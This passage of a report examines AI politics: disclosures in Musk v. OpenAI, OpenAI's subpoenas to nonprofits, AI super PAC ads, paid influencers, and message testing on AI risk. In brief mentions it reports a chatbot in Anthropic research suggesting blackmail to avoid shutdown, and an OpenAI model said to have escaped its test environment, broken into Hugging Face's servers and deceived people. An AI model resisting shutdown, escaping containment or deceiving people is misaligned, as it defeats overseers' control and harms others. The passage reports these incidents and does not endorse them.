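OpenAI's version is also selective, and one entry has a visible cut. It omits a line from September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", which *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes from the judge's order. OpenAI prints Brockman's prediction of a "very nasty fight" under 6 November 2017, but Roytburg places it some days later. A reader would need the court exhibit to settle these points.

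Whether the journal contradicts what the founders told Musk remains disputed. Roytburg writes that Brockman and Altman had assured Musk OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI says nobody lied to him and that the founders never accepted his terms. The jury did not resolve this, because it found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) suggested that both sides were surrendering the "moral high ground", which Musk had said in the 2017 call was "absolutely vital" to keep.

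The private records match the public warnings about AI risk. In the notes of that call, another founder, Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the mission should be to minimise existential risk. When Altman texted Musk in February 2023 that Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt, Musk apologised for the hurt but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He may have been justifying himself, but he was not addressing the public. These few lines are modest evidence against the theory that AI leaders talk about catastrophe only for show.

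### Subpoenas to advocacy groups

OpenAI also used the lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas. The groups called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation.

One of them was Encode, which later helped organise the July 2026 letter on pacing AI. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy delivered his as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He waited to tell the full story until California's governor had signed SB 53, an AI safety bill that Encode supported.

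OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and any communications between the group, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed, according to thezvi in *OpenAI #15*. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes him as saying in response to the subpoena that OpenAI seemed "to have a hard time believing" that Encode's staff simply cared about the issue. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, another recipient, said OpenAI demanded all of his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. The Decoder quotes him as saying he would have answered "man I wish" if the company had just asked whether Musk funded him.

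Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that having a sheriff deliver them was standard. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only submitted comments on making the bill consistent with other standards.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about Musk's money, since he was suing the company and owned a competitor. That does not obviously justify demanding every message a small nonprofit had exchanged with a legislator. Such a demand can do harm even if the group hands nothing over, because an official or whistleblower who wrote to it in confidence now has to consider that an AI company's lawyers might read the message.

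### A chat server after an attack

On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked Altman's San Francisco home with an incendiary device. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, as OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported. Reporters soon found messages he had posted on a Discord chat server run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

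The phrase that spread was "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) dates it to 3 December 2025, four months before the attack. On its own, it could refer to a petition, a protest or something worse. As with the old Brazilian posts about Dilma Rousseff, later events changed the context of the words, though nobody had edited them.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI does not identify that message. It says he had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events, contrary to commentators who called him a "PauseAI activist".

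Stop AI, a separate group that uses civil disobedience, said he had asked on its public forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups have a strong reason to distance themselves from him, though other members of a public forum could contradict their accounts.

The Independent's *Sam Altman suspect issued eerie warning to tech CEOs* (2026) mentions a report that the suspect had mused in an internet chat about "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", apparently a reference to the 2024 killing of a health insurance executive. The article does not identify the chat, so it gives no basis for attributing the remark to PauseAI's server.

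Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric could radicalise anxious young followers even without calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. Weiss-Blatt's claim is about the effect of public warnings, and 34 chat messages can't test it. In those messages, though, PauseAI's moderators acted consistently with the group's public statements about violence.

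The server was public, so anyone could read it without a leak. That makes a campaign group answerable for what strangers write there as well as for its own words. Deleting strangers' messages can make things worse. A PauseAI moderator began removing the suspect's messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Deleting them all would have looked like a cover-up and destroyed the group's best evidence that it had nothing to hide.

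### What each route requires

| Route | What it requires | What usually comes out |
|---|---|---|
| A recipient passes on a copy | one willing reader | the whole text or a few phrases, often within days |
| A recording | someone in the room with a phone | the speaker's exact words, from wherever the recording starts |
| Court disclosure | a lawsuit, and a filing open to the public | extracts chosen by each side, sometimes with full exhibits |
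| A public records request | a record held by a government body that the law covers | whole documents, often late and with parts blacked out |
| An open chat server | an account | every message that nobody has deleted |
| The author's own release | a decision to publish | the complete text, possibly written with outsiders in mind |

Court disclosure is slow but can reach further into private writing than the other routes. It exposed a private journal and text messages between two people. It also gives both sides the documents, so OpenAI could answer a short quotation with a longer one. Anthropic could have answered The Information by publishing Amodei's whole memo, but it would then have been spreading the insults itself.

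Public records laws can expose what advocates write to officials. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress. If a group emails a briefing paper on AI risk to the Commerce Department, the paper may become available to anyone who asks, but the law would not give them access to the same paper in a senator's office. Agencies can black out some material, such as trade secrets, though redacted documents may persuade readers less, as they did in Nyhan's experiments.

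### Briefings that leave no record

Nobody knows how often private briefings leak. American lobbying reports can show that an organisation lobbied Congress on a particular bill, but not what its staff said in the meeting. If a legislator's aide describes the meeting to an AI company's lobbyist, the message reaches a hostile audience without leaving a document for anyone to find.

Researchers can't work out how often briefings leak by counting news stories. Suppose, using invented figures, that reporters uncovered ten leaked briefings in a year. The public leak rate would be 1% if advocates gave 1,000 briefings, but only 0.1% if they gave 10,000. If nine out of ten leaks stayed private, as with the aide at lunch, the true rates would be ten times higher. A researcher would need real figures for both the number of briefings and the share of leaks that become public.

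An advocacy group could try to measure how often its messages leak by giving each office a slightly different wording and watching for those versions elsewhere, as some companies do to catch leakers. This would detect copied text better than it would detect gossip. It would be risky, because an official who discovered the trick might reasonably refuse to meet the group again.

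## Targeted ads and published message tests on AI

A political ad on Facebook or YouTube goes into an ad archive that anyone can search, whereas a private briefing may leave no record. The ad's buyer chooses which voters the platform shows it to, but everyone else can find it in the archive.

### What an ad archive holds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, run such archives. Before buying political ads, an advertiser has to verify its identity and say who is paying. The platform then publishes each ad with the payer's name, the dates it ran, and ranges for how much it cost and how many times it was shown. Meta also breaks down the viewers by age, gender and region.

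The archives let researchers count what they could once only guess at. The *Final 2024 Report* (2024) from Syracuse University's Institute for Democracy, Journalism and Citizenship used data on Meta's platforms to put the combined total for the Biden, Harris and Trump campaigns at more than 6 billion impressions, or showings of an ad. One person can account for hundreds of impressions, so the total is a poor measure of how many people the campaigns reached.

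Coverage is much patchier elsewhere, as Putterman (2024) found when checking one group's ads for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

| Channel | What an outsider can look up |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, YouTube | the ad, the payer, the dates, ranges for cost and showings |
| X | in 2024, no way to search for ads aimed at US users |
| TikTok | no official record, because it banned political ads in 2019, though some got through |
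| Text messages | nothing, unless a recipient shares one |
| Paid influencer posts | the post, but often not who paid for it |

*AI Super PACs* (2026), by the watchdog Tech Oversight Project, collects ads from ten groups with money from the technology industry. The project campaigns against large technology companies, so it has a motive to search thoroughly, but it warns that it can't catalogue every digital ad and asks readers to send in any it has missed.

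A viewer may also learn very little from the payer's name. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces American campaign finance law. The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, alleged that two AI-funded committees had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two companies registered in Delaware on the same day, both of which listed mail centres as their addresses. If so, an archive would show who paid for an ad, but nobody could find out who made it.

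### The same money behind opposite ads

The two committees in the complaint, Think Big and American Mission, are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they act independently of candidates. Both get money from Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI rules it thinks would constrain innovation. A rival network, Public First Action, wants stronger safety rules.

For *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) used Google's ad archive and FEC filings to analyse more than 300 online video ad campaigns for or against candidates in the 2026 midterm elections. Koltai works for Bellingcat, an outlet that investigates using public records.

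| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($125 million in all) | Anthropic ($40 million) |
| Passed to its super PAC for Democrats | $20 million to Think Big | $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy |
| Passed to its super PAC for Republicans | $20 million to American Mission | $7.9 million to Defending Our Values |

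Public First Action also gave $1 million to a bipartisan committee, Public First PAC, which passed $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values. Through both routes combined, Public First Action's Democratic arm received more than twice as much as its Republican one.

Koltai found that both networks ran ads that sounded friendly or hostile to Donald Trump depending on the voters they were aimed at. In one network, Think Big told Utah voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. In the other, Jobs and Democracy ran an ad backing the Democrat Colin Allred and Defending Our Values ran one backing the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, both in Texas. None of these four ads mentions AI.

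In June, Wieder reported in the Los Angeles Times on two similar ads paid for with AI money. One quoted Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and the other praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies. Wieder joked about how generic the text was.

The ads in each pair don't contradict each other as two conflicting promises about a ban on AI would. McAdams may well have fought MAGA while Gober fought for it, and the payer could make both claims to the same audience without saying anything false. A voter who saw both ads would learn that the payer doesn't much care who wins the argument over Trump and wants something neither ad mentions.

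Someone who looks up Think Big in the archive will find only Think Big's ads, and has to check the FEC filings to learn that American Mission gets money from the same source. Titova's model of targeted advertising led her to recommend publishing all campaign ads. The archives nearly do that, but voters also need to know which ads belong together. Until someone like Koltai connects the ads, the groups' party-specific names keep the two audiences separate.

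Even the filings don't identify every donor. Public First Action is a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, and its support from Anthropic is known because Anthropic announced it. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the money from being spent on elections. If that condition covers all of Anthropic's gifts, the $24.3 million that Public First Action passed to super PACs came from donors voters can't identify. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI.

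The AI industry's ads understandably avoid the subject of AI, since distrust of the technology crosses party lines. The safety side also avoids the subject, which is harder to explain because that distrust ought to help it. Its strategists may have judged that other subjects win more votes, since few voters rank AI among their most important issues.

The two parties' committees received equal payments, but Leading the Future's network has treated the parties differently. By mid-2026, according to Citation Needed's tracker, the network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. Much of the opposing money may have gone to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where candidate Alex Bores had sponsored a state AI safety law. Sledge calculates that the two networks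 together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million on all primaries.

Ads can hurt candidates who had no say in them. A super PAC acts independently by law, so if Utah Democrats resent learning where the money behind the McAdams ad came from, McAdams may lose votes while Think Big loses nothing it values. The break-even rule assumes that whoever tailors a message also bears the harm if it leaks. When a leak harms someone else instead, the speaker will take more risks than the rule allows.

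Some groups announce their tailoring in advance. In July 2026, Public First Action said it would spend $15 million to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, Washington Examiner). A liberal supporter who reads this discovers very little, because the group has already said what it is doing and for whom.

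### Two versions of Kamala Harris

Before the 2024 presidential election, Building America's Future, a conservative nonprofit with backing from Elon Musk, ran contradictory ads about Kamala Harris and the war in Gaza. The group told Muslim and Arab voters in Michigan that Harris stood firmly with Israel, and told Jewish voters in Pennsylvania that she sided with the Palestinians. It opposed Harris and meant each version to turn the voters who received it against her.

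These ads fail the same-room test. A Michigan voter who also saw the Pennsylvania ad would have good reason to disbelieve both, unlike a voter who saw both the McAdams and Gober ads. Putterman credits the news site 404 Media with the discovery. Its article appeared on 18 October, 18 days before the election, which was early enough for voters to hear about it, but nobody seems to have measured whether those who did changed their minds.

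The same group, under the name Progress 2028, then spent $350,000 on Facebook and Instagram ads that looked like Harris's own and ran in seven swing states. In one, Progress 2028 said it was "thrilled" to have her support for a ban on fracking, a position she had dropped by 2020. The ads correctly named Progress 2028 as their funder, but Robert Weissman of the watchdog Public Citizen told NPR that this made the deception worse, because the name sounded like a group of Harris supporters. Meta decided that the ads didn't break its rules on deceptive behaviour.

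Progress 2028 also sent text messages, which did not name who paid for them. Reporters learned what was in them because a Republican voter in Pennsylvania passed some on. A campaign that wants to keep one audience from seeing what it tells another would therefore do better with texts than with Facebook ads, although any recipient can still share a screenshot.

### Paid influencers

A group that pays a TikTok creator directly doesn't buy an ad from the platform, so the payment creates no entry in an ad archive. Groups on both sides of the AI debate have paid creators this way.

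Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reprints long extracts from an investigation by Taylor Lorenz in WIRED. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China. In the sample script, the creator worries that China could get "personal data from me and my kids" and ends with "I'm Team USA!!!" The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle. According to a briefing document, it now also wanted left-leaning political commentators, business leaders and male lifestyle influencers.

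Two mothers with large followings posted videos about keeping AI development in America. Both labelled the videos as advertisements but didn't say who had paid for them, so viewers couldn't tell that the money came from the network that was praising a "MAGA warrior" in Texas.

The campaign came to light because the agency invited Lorenz to take part. Recruiting influencers means pitching to many strangers who publish for a living, and by the listener formula used earlier, even a small chance that each will talk adds up quickly. The sponsor's instructions are probably a bigger liability than the videos, which are meant to be public.

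On the safety side, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship that required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The British nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total for its videos in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science show that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

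Green's case shows that sponsorship doesn't buy a reliable messenger. When asked for comment, he said he took several views of AI seriously and leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI, the sponsor, exists to warn that it might. His candour may make the sponsored episode more credible, since he evidently hadn't agreed to say whatever the sponsor believed.

Another creator, Drew Spartz, had a video flop when its title said that a chatbot had suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. After finding a detail further into Anthropic's research paper, he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. He didn't invent the word, since it came from the paper, but critics of AI warnings like to find choices of this sort.

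### The tests and their critics

A message test is a survey, experiment or focus group that measures which wording persuades which group. In Goffman's terms, the results are backstage material, like Frank Luntz's memo on climate language, but many groups that test messages about AI publish their results.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of PauseAI and Stop AI, wrote about early message tests in a two-part article called "The AI Panic Campaign". Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, a newsletter item from before the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, summarises her case. She reported that two groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, used surveys to find which stories best convinced people that AI could cause extinction, and broke down the results by age, gender and politics. "Dangerous AI"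 worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the groups were manipulating public opinion to win support for severe restrictions on AI.

This tailoring is mild, since someone who fears superintelligent AI also thinks it dangerous and could use both phrases in one sentence. An early test by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, described in *Paper summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined how well communication about extinction worked on the American and Dutch public, rather than looking for a separate message for each party.

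There is also reason to doubt such party differences. A reader of the summary warned against drawing conclusions from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys, without adjusting the sample. Its participants are well educated, and 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Trump. A sample of 1,000 such voters would include only 260 Trump voters. A result for that group alone would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and a gap between the parties would have to exceed about seven points to be unlikely to arise by chance.

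Weiss-Blatt's wider accusation rests on funding rather than on the tests. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's AI coverage, she wrote of a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" and traced half a billion dollars from effective altruist donors to work on extinction risk. The money explains how the idea spread so fast, but it doesn't show that the people spreading it disbelieved it, because donors who believed it would have spent the money the same way.

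A later test came from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a public funding request on Manifund, the group asked for $52,750 and promised to publish everything and to advise at least two large advocacy groups. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder, reports the British results from March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental damage scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

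Weiss-Blatt wrote about the study in her newsletter. Reletter's directory listing, *AI PANIC*, presents it as insight into a shift in "AI doomers' messaging" after years of extinction warnings that had failed to catch on. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and entrepreneur, then credited her blog in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, an open letter to his readers about a large British study, almost certainly the same one. He told them to expect a flood of arguments about warfare and the environment. The study had been written to help campaigners, but within weeks their opponents were using it as a guide to the campaigners' arguments.

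Ng described the results much as the testers would have, but labeled them propaganda rather than "what will move people to act." Nobody had to break a confidence or distort the findings for this to happen.

Ng's objection is more careful than Weiss-Blatt's. He wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, and he takes job losses and harm to children seriously. He distrusts an organisation that surveys the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. When he hears an argument now, he asks whether the speaker has a consistent position or is promoting whichever concern they think will work at the moment.

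### The testers' defence

Social Change Lab argues for the research by noting that most people say they are worried about AI and want stronger rules, yet few join a campaign or write to a politician. Without evidence, it argues, advocates would keep guessing why. Its request also lists ways the project could fail, including the risk that messages that work in a survey may not work elsewhere. Noah Wilson, who ran a smaller pilot, wrote that the goal "isn't to spread panic or fear-mongering" but to make AI safety a mainstream concern.

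Some tests favour other appeals over fear. An Oxford dissertation, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message raised people's sense of the risk. But showing that regulation could work seemed to matter even more than inducing fear for winning support for it, which gives advocates a reason to explain their policies properly.

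Others are closer to what Ng has in mind. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that, among 1,794 people in three countries, stories about a single identifiable victim raised concern about AI more than stories built on statistics. The stories had this effect because they were vivid, and a vivid story can be about something very rare.

Some published advice reads a lot like Luntz's. Safe to Say, an unsigned website with separate sections for policymakers, the press and the public, tells advocates to avoid the label "AI safety" because people increasingly hear it as partisan. It recommends comparing AI with other industries that must meet safety standards. Dropping an off-putting label differs, though, from Luntz's advice on scientific doubt, which meant pressing a claim he expected to fail.

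The harder case is an advocate who talks about a different risk from the one they fear. The LessWrong essay recommends talking to people about data centres, children and livelihoods in terms each group recognises, partly because the resulting rules may overlap with those needed for the most powerful AI. The author writes of data centre protesters, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." A protester who found that sentence might feel used, though the author wants anyone who starts from a local worry to end up with a fuller picture.

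To separate emphasis from manipulation, it helps to ask whether the advocate believes what they are saying about jobs or children, and whether the policy they ask for would address that concern. A parent who backs independent testing of chatbots for the sake of a child's safety gets what they were promised. The same parent has reason to complain if their signature ends up supporting a treaty on superintelligence that they never heard about. The essay calls the overlap between the two kinds of rules its "least proven claim".

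### Whether the wording needs to differ

Advocates can avoid most of the risk of leaks if one message works nearly as well for everybody, but not if each group needs its own. Tests since late 2025 tend to suggest that one message can work nearly as well, but none of them is conclusive.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk (here, the risk of human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages. Each respondent saw each message about three times, alongside different alternatives. Asking people to choose avoids a common problem with ratings, where many respondents give everything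 a high score.

Messages about jobs performed best, followed by messages about children. Messages about children also varied least in performance, so their exact wording hardly mattered. Existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. The party difference was in messages about weapons of mass destruction, which appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. In general, a message's theme mattered more than the technique used to present it.

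Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction do badly because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. These reasons are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. It also measured only relative appeal, so the message that finished last may still have persuaded people, and the winner may have persuaded them only slightly. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI, and they say openly that concern about everyday harms can create political demand for measures against the larger risks.

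Their findings match Social Change Lab's on extinction but differ on which message ranked first. The top message in any test is only the best of those tested, and the most likely explanation for the difference is that the six American themes didn't include environmental damage, which won easily in Britain.

The evidence that the public has lost interest in catastrophe is also weaker than it looks. Trippenbach and colleagues write that about 60% of people have consistently said they are concerned about losing control of AI, citing the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work. The LessWrong essay cites the same foundation for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The two figures presumably come from different questions, and an advocate choosing a message would need to compare the wording before relying on either.

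Focus groups run by the research firm Engagious suggest that catastrophe can be discussed with both conservatives and liberals if it comes up at the right point. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, in late July and mid-August, with separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which sentences they like.

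One storyline worked with all four groups:

1. Present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, broke into Hugging Face's servers and deceived people.
3. Future dangers: people using AI to cause catastrophes or control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Specific remedies, such as government testing, compulsory reporting of incidents, an emergency "kill switch" and tighter controls on chip exports.

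The July script lacked the second step and relied instead on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Advocates who quote the heads of AI companies therefore seem to be addressing liberals without meaning to. In August the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of the escape, and future dangers stopped sounding like fearmongering to participants. Most of them hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

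Liberals and conservatives still differed on some points. Conservatives disliked the general idea of "more regulation" but accepted specific measures. Liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Conservatives cared more about China getting advanced chips. Some conservative men thought it pointless for the United States to restrain itself alone, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. The message "AI is dehumanizing" did slightly better with liberals.

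Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and focus groups are small. The second script also differed from the first in more than one way. For example, it included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced a weak line about AI making people dumber. The escape probably accounts for most of the improvement, but the comparison can't prove it. Most importantly, Engagious never compared the shared storyline with a separate script for each side, so its results show that one message can work for both but don't rule out a benefit from tailoring.

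Larger surveys support the idea of common ground. *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June poll by the AI policy research group AIPI, found that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Neither party has enough voters to produce majorities that large alone. The largest demographic split was by age. Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a public guide for candidates of any party, says that Republicans and Democrats are equally concerned about AI in daily life. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) offers advocates one set of explanations, metaphors and values, tested in experiments and focus groups, for use with the whole public.

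Opponents of regulation can also use published polling. In a survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, with similar shares among Republicans (66%) and Democrats (64%). Support for limits fell when people considered that China might take the lead, though only a minority preferred rapid development even then. This may be why Build American AI's influencers talked about China, and it suggests that the argument doesn't appeal only to conservatives.

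Advocates may need to tailor the messenger more than the message. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, from the Institute for Family Studies, tested strongly worded statements about AI and found that voters agreed more with those by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. Tailoring the messenger is also safer than tailoring the claim. If a liberal sees Hawley making the same argument that a union leader made last week, the advocate has to explain an odd alliance but has not made contradictory claims.

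Advocates may not need to drop extinction from their messages. After Coxon's resignation, Lennard raised the worry from the left that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. SciTechDaily reports that people who read apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to the harms AI is already doing. An advocate who puts jobs first and catastrophe third, as in the Engagious storyline, can tell every audience everything they believe.

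So the gain from tailoring the content looks small, and by the break-even rule a small gain justifies only a small risk of a leak. Changing the order or emphasis takes little work and is easy to defend. Writing a separate case for each party probably isn't worth it for most advocates, unless they have tested separate cases against a shared one and found a large difference.

### What voters do when they find out

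There seems to be no direct evidence that exposing an AI group's paired ads, or its message tests, changed anyone's opinion. Bellingcat published Koltai's study on 2 November 2026, the day before the election, which left no time for a poll.

Bores's campaign is the most quoted example of a backlash. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he was far from the front of the field when Leading the Future made him its first target, and the attention helped his campaign. Bores said the group sounded "terrified". But voters in his district were reacting to an industry's open attack on a candidate, not to a discovery that it was saying something different elsewhere.

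Sledge's figures show that the networks pulled back later in the year, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how much the public had come to dislike AI. Anger about data centres and jobs can explain that dislike even if ad archives played no part in it.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings on people who were about to talk to a chatbot that would try to change their minds. Some read a general warning and others read none. In the second study, a third group also learned the chatbot's specific motives. As the title indicates, a brief warning helped people resist. The third condition resembles what Koltai adds to an archive, since "paid for by Think Big" is a general notice and "paid for by investors who want lighter AI rules"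 gives a motive. But a chatbot isn't an ad, and participants read the warning before the message, whereas most voters would read an exposé afterwards.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) tested reactions in the United States and Britain to campaigns that use AI to contact voters. People who thought AI risky penalised such campaigns more heavily and were more inclined to avoid them in future. This suggests that a campaign can lose support because of how it contacts voters, independently of what it tells them. Safety groups may be particularly affected, since their supporters are the people most likely to object to the use of AI to tailor messages.

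The little available evidence suggests that exposing the message tests did no visible harm with the general public. Weiss-Blatt has publicised the tests since 2023 and Ng wrote about them for a large readership in 2026, yet Quinnipiac's September poll still found overwhelming support for compulsory safety standards. Most respondents had surely never heard of the tests. An official or journalist who follows the subject might have, and no poll would detect a change in how they treat advocates afterwards.

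An experiment on ads would be simple to run, and the ads it would need are already in Google's archive. Researchers could show one group of Utah Democrats the McAdams ad alone, and a second group the same ad followed by the Gober ad and the name of the common funder. They would then ask both groups about the candidate, the funder and AI regulation. If half the first group supported McAdams, detecting a five-point drop would take about 1,600 people in each group.
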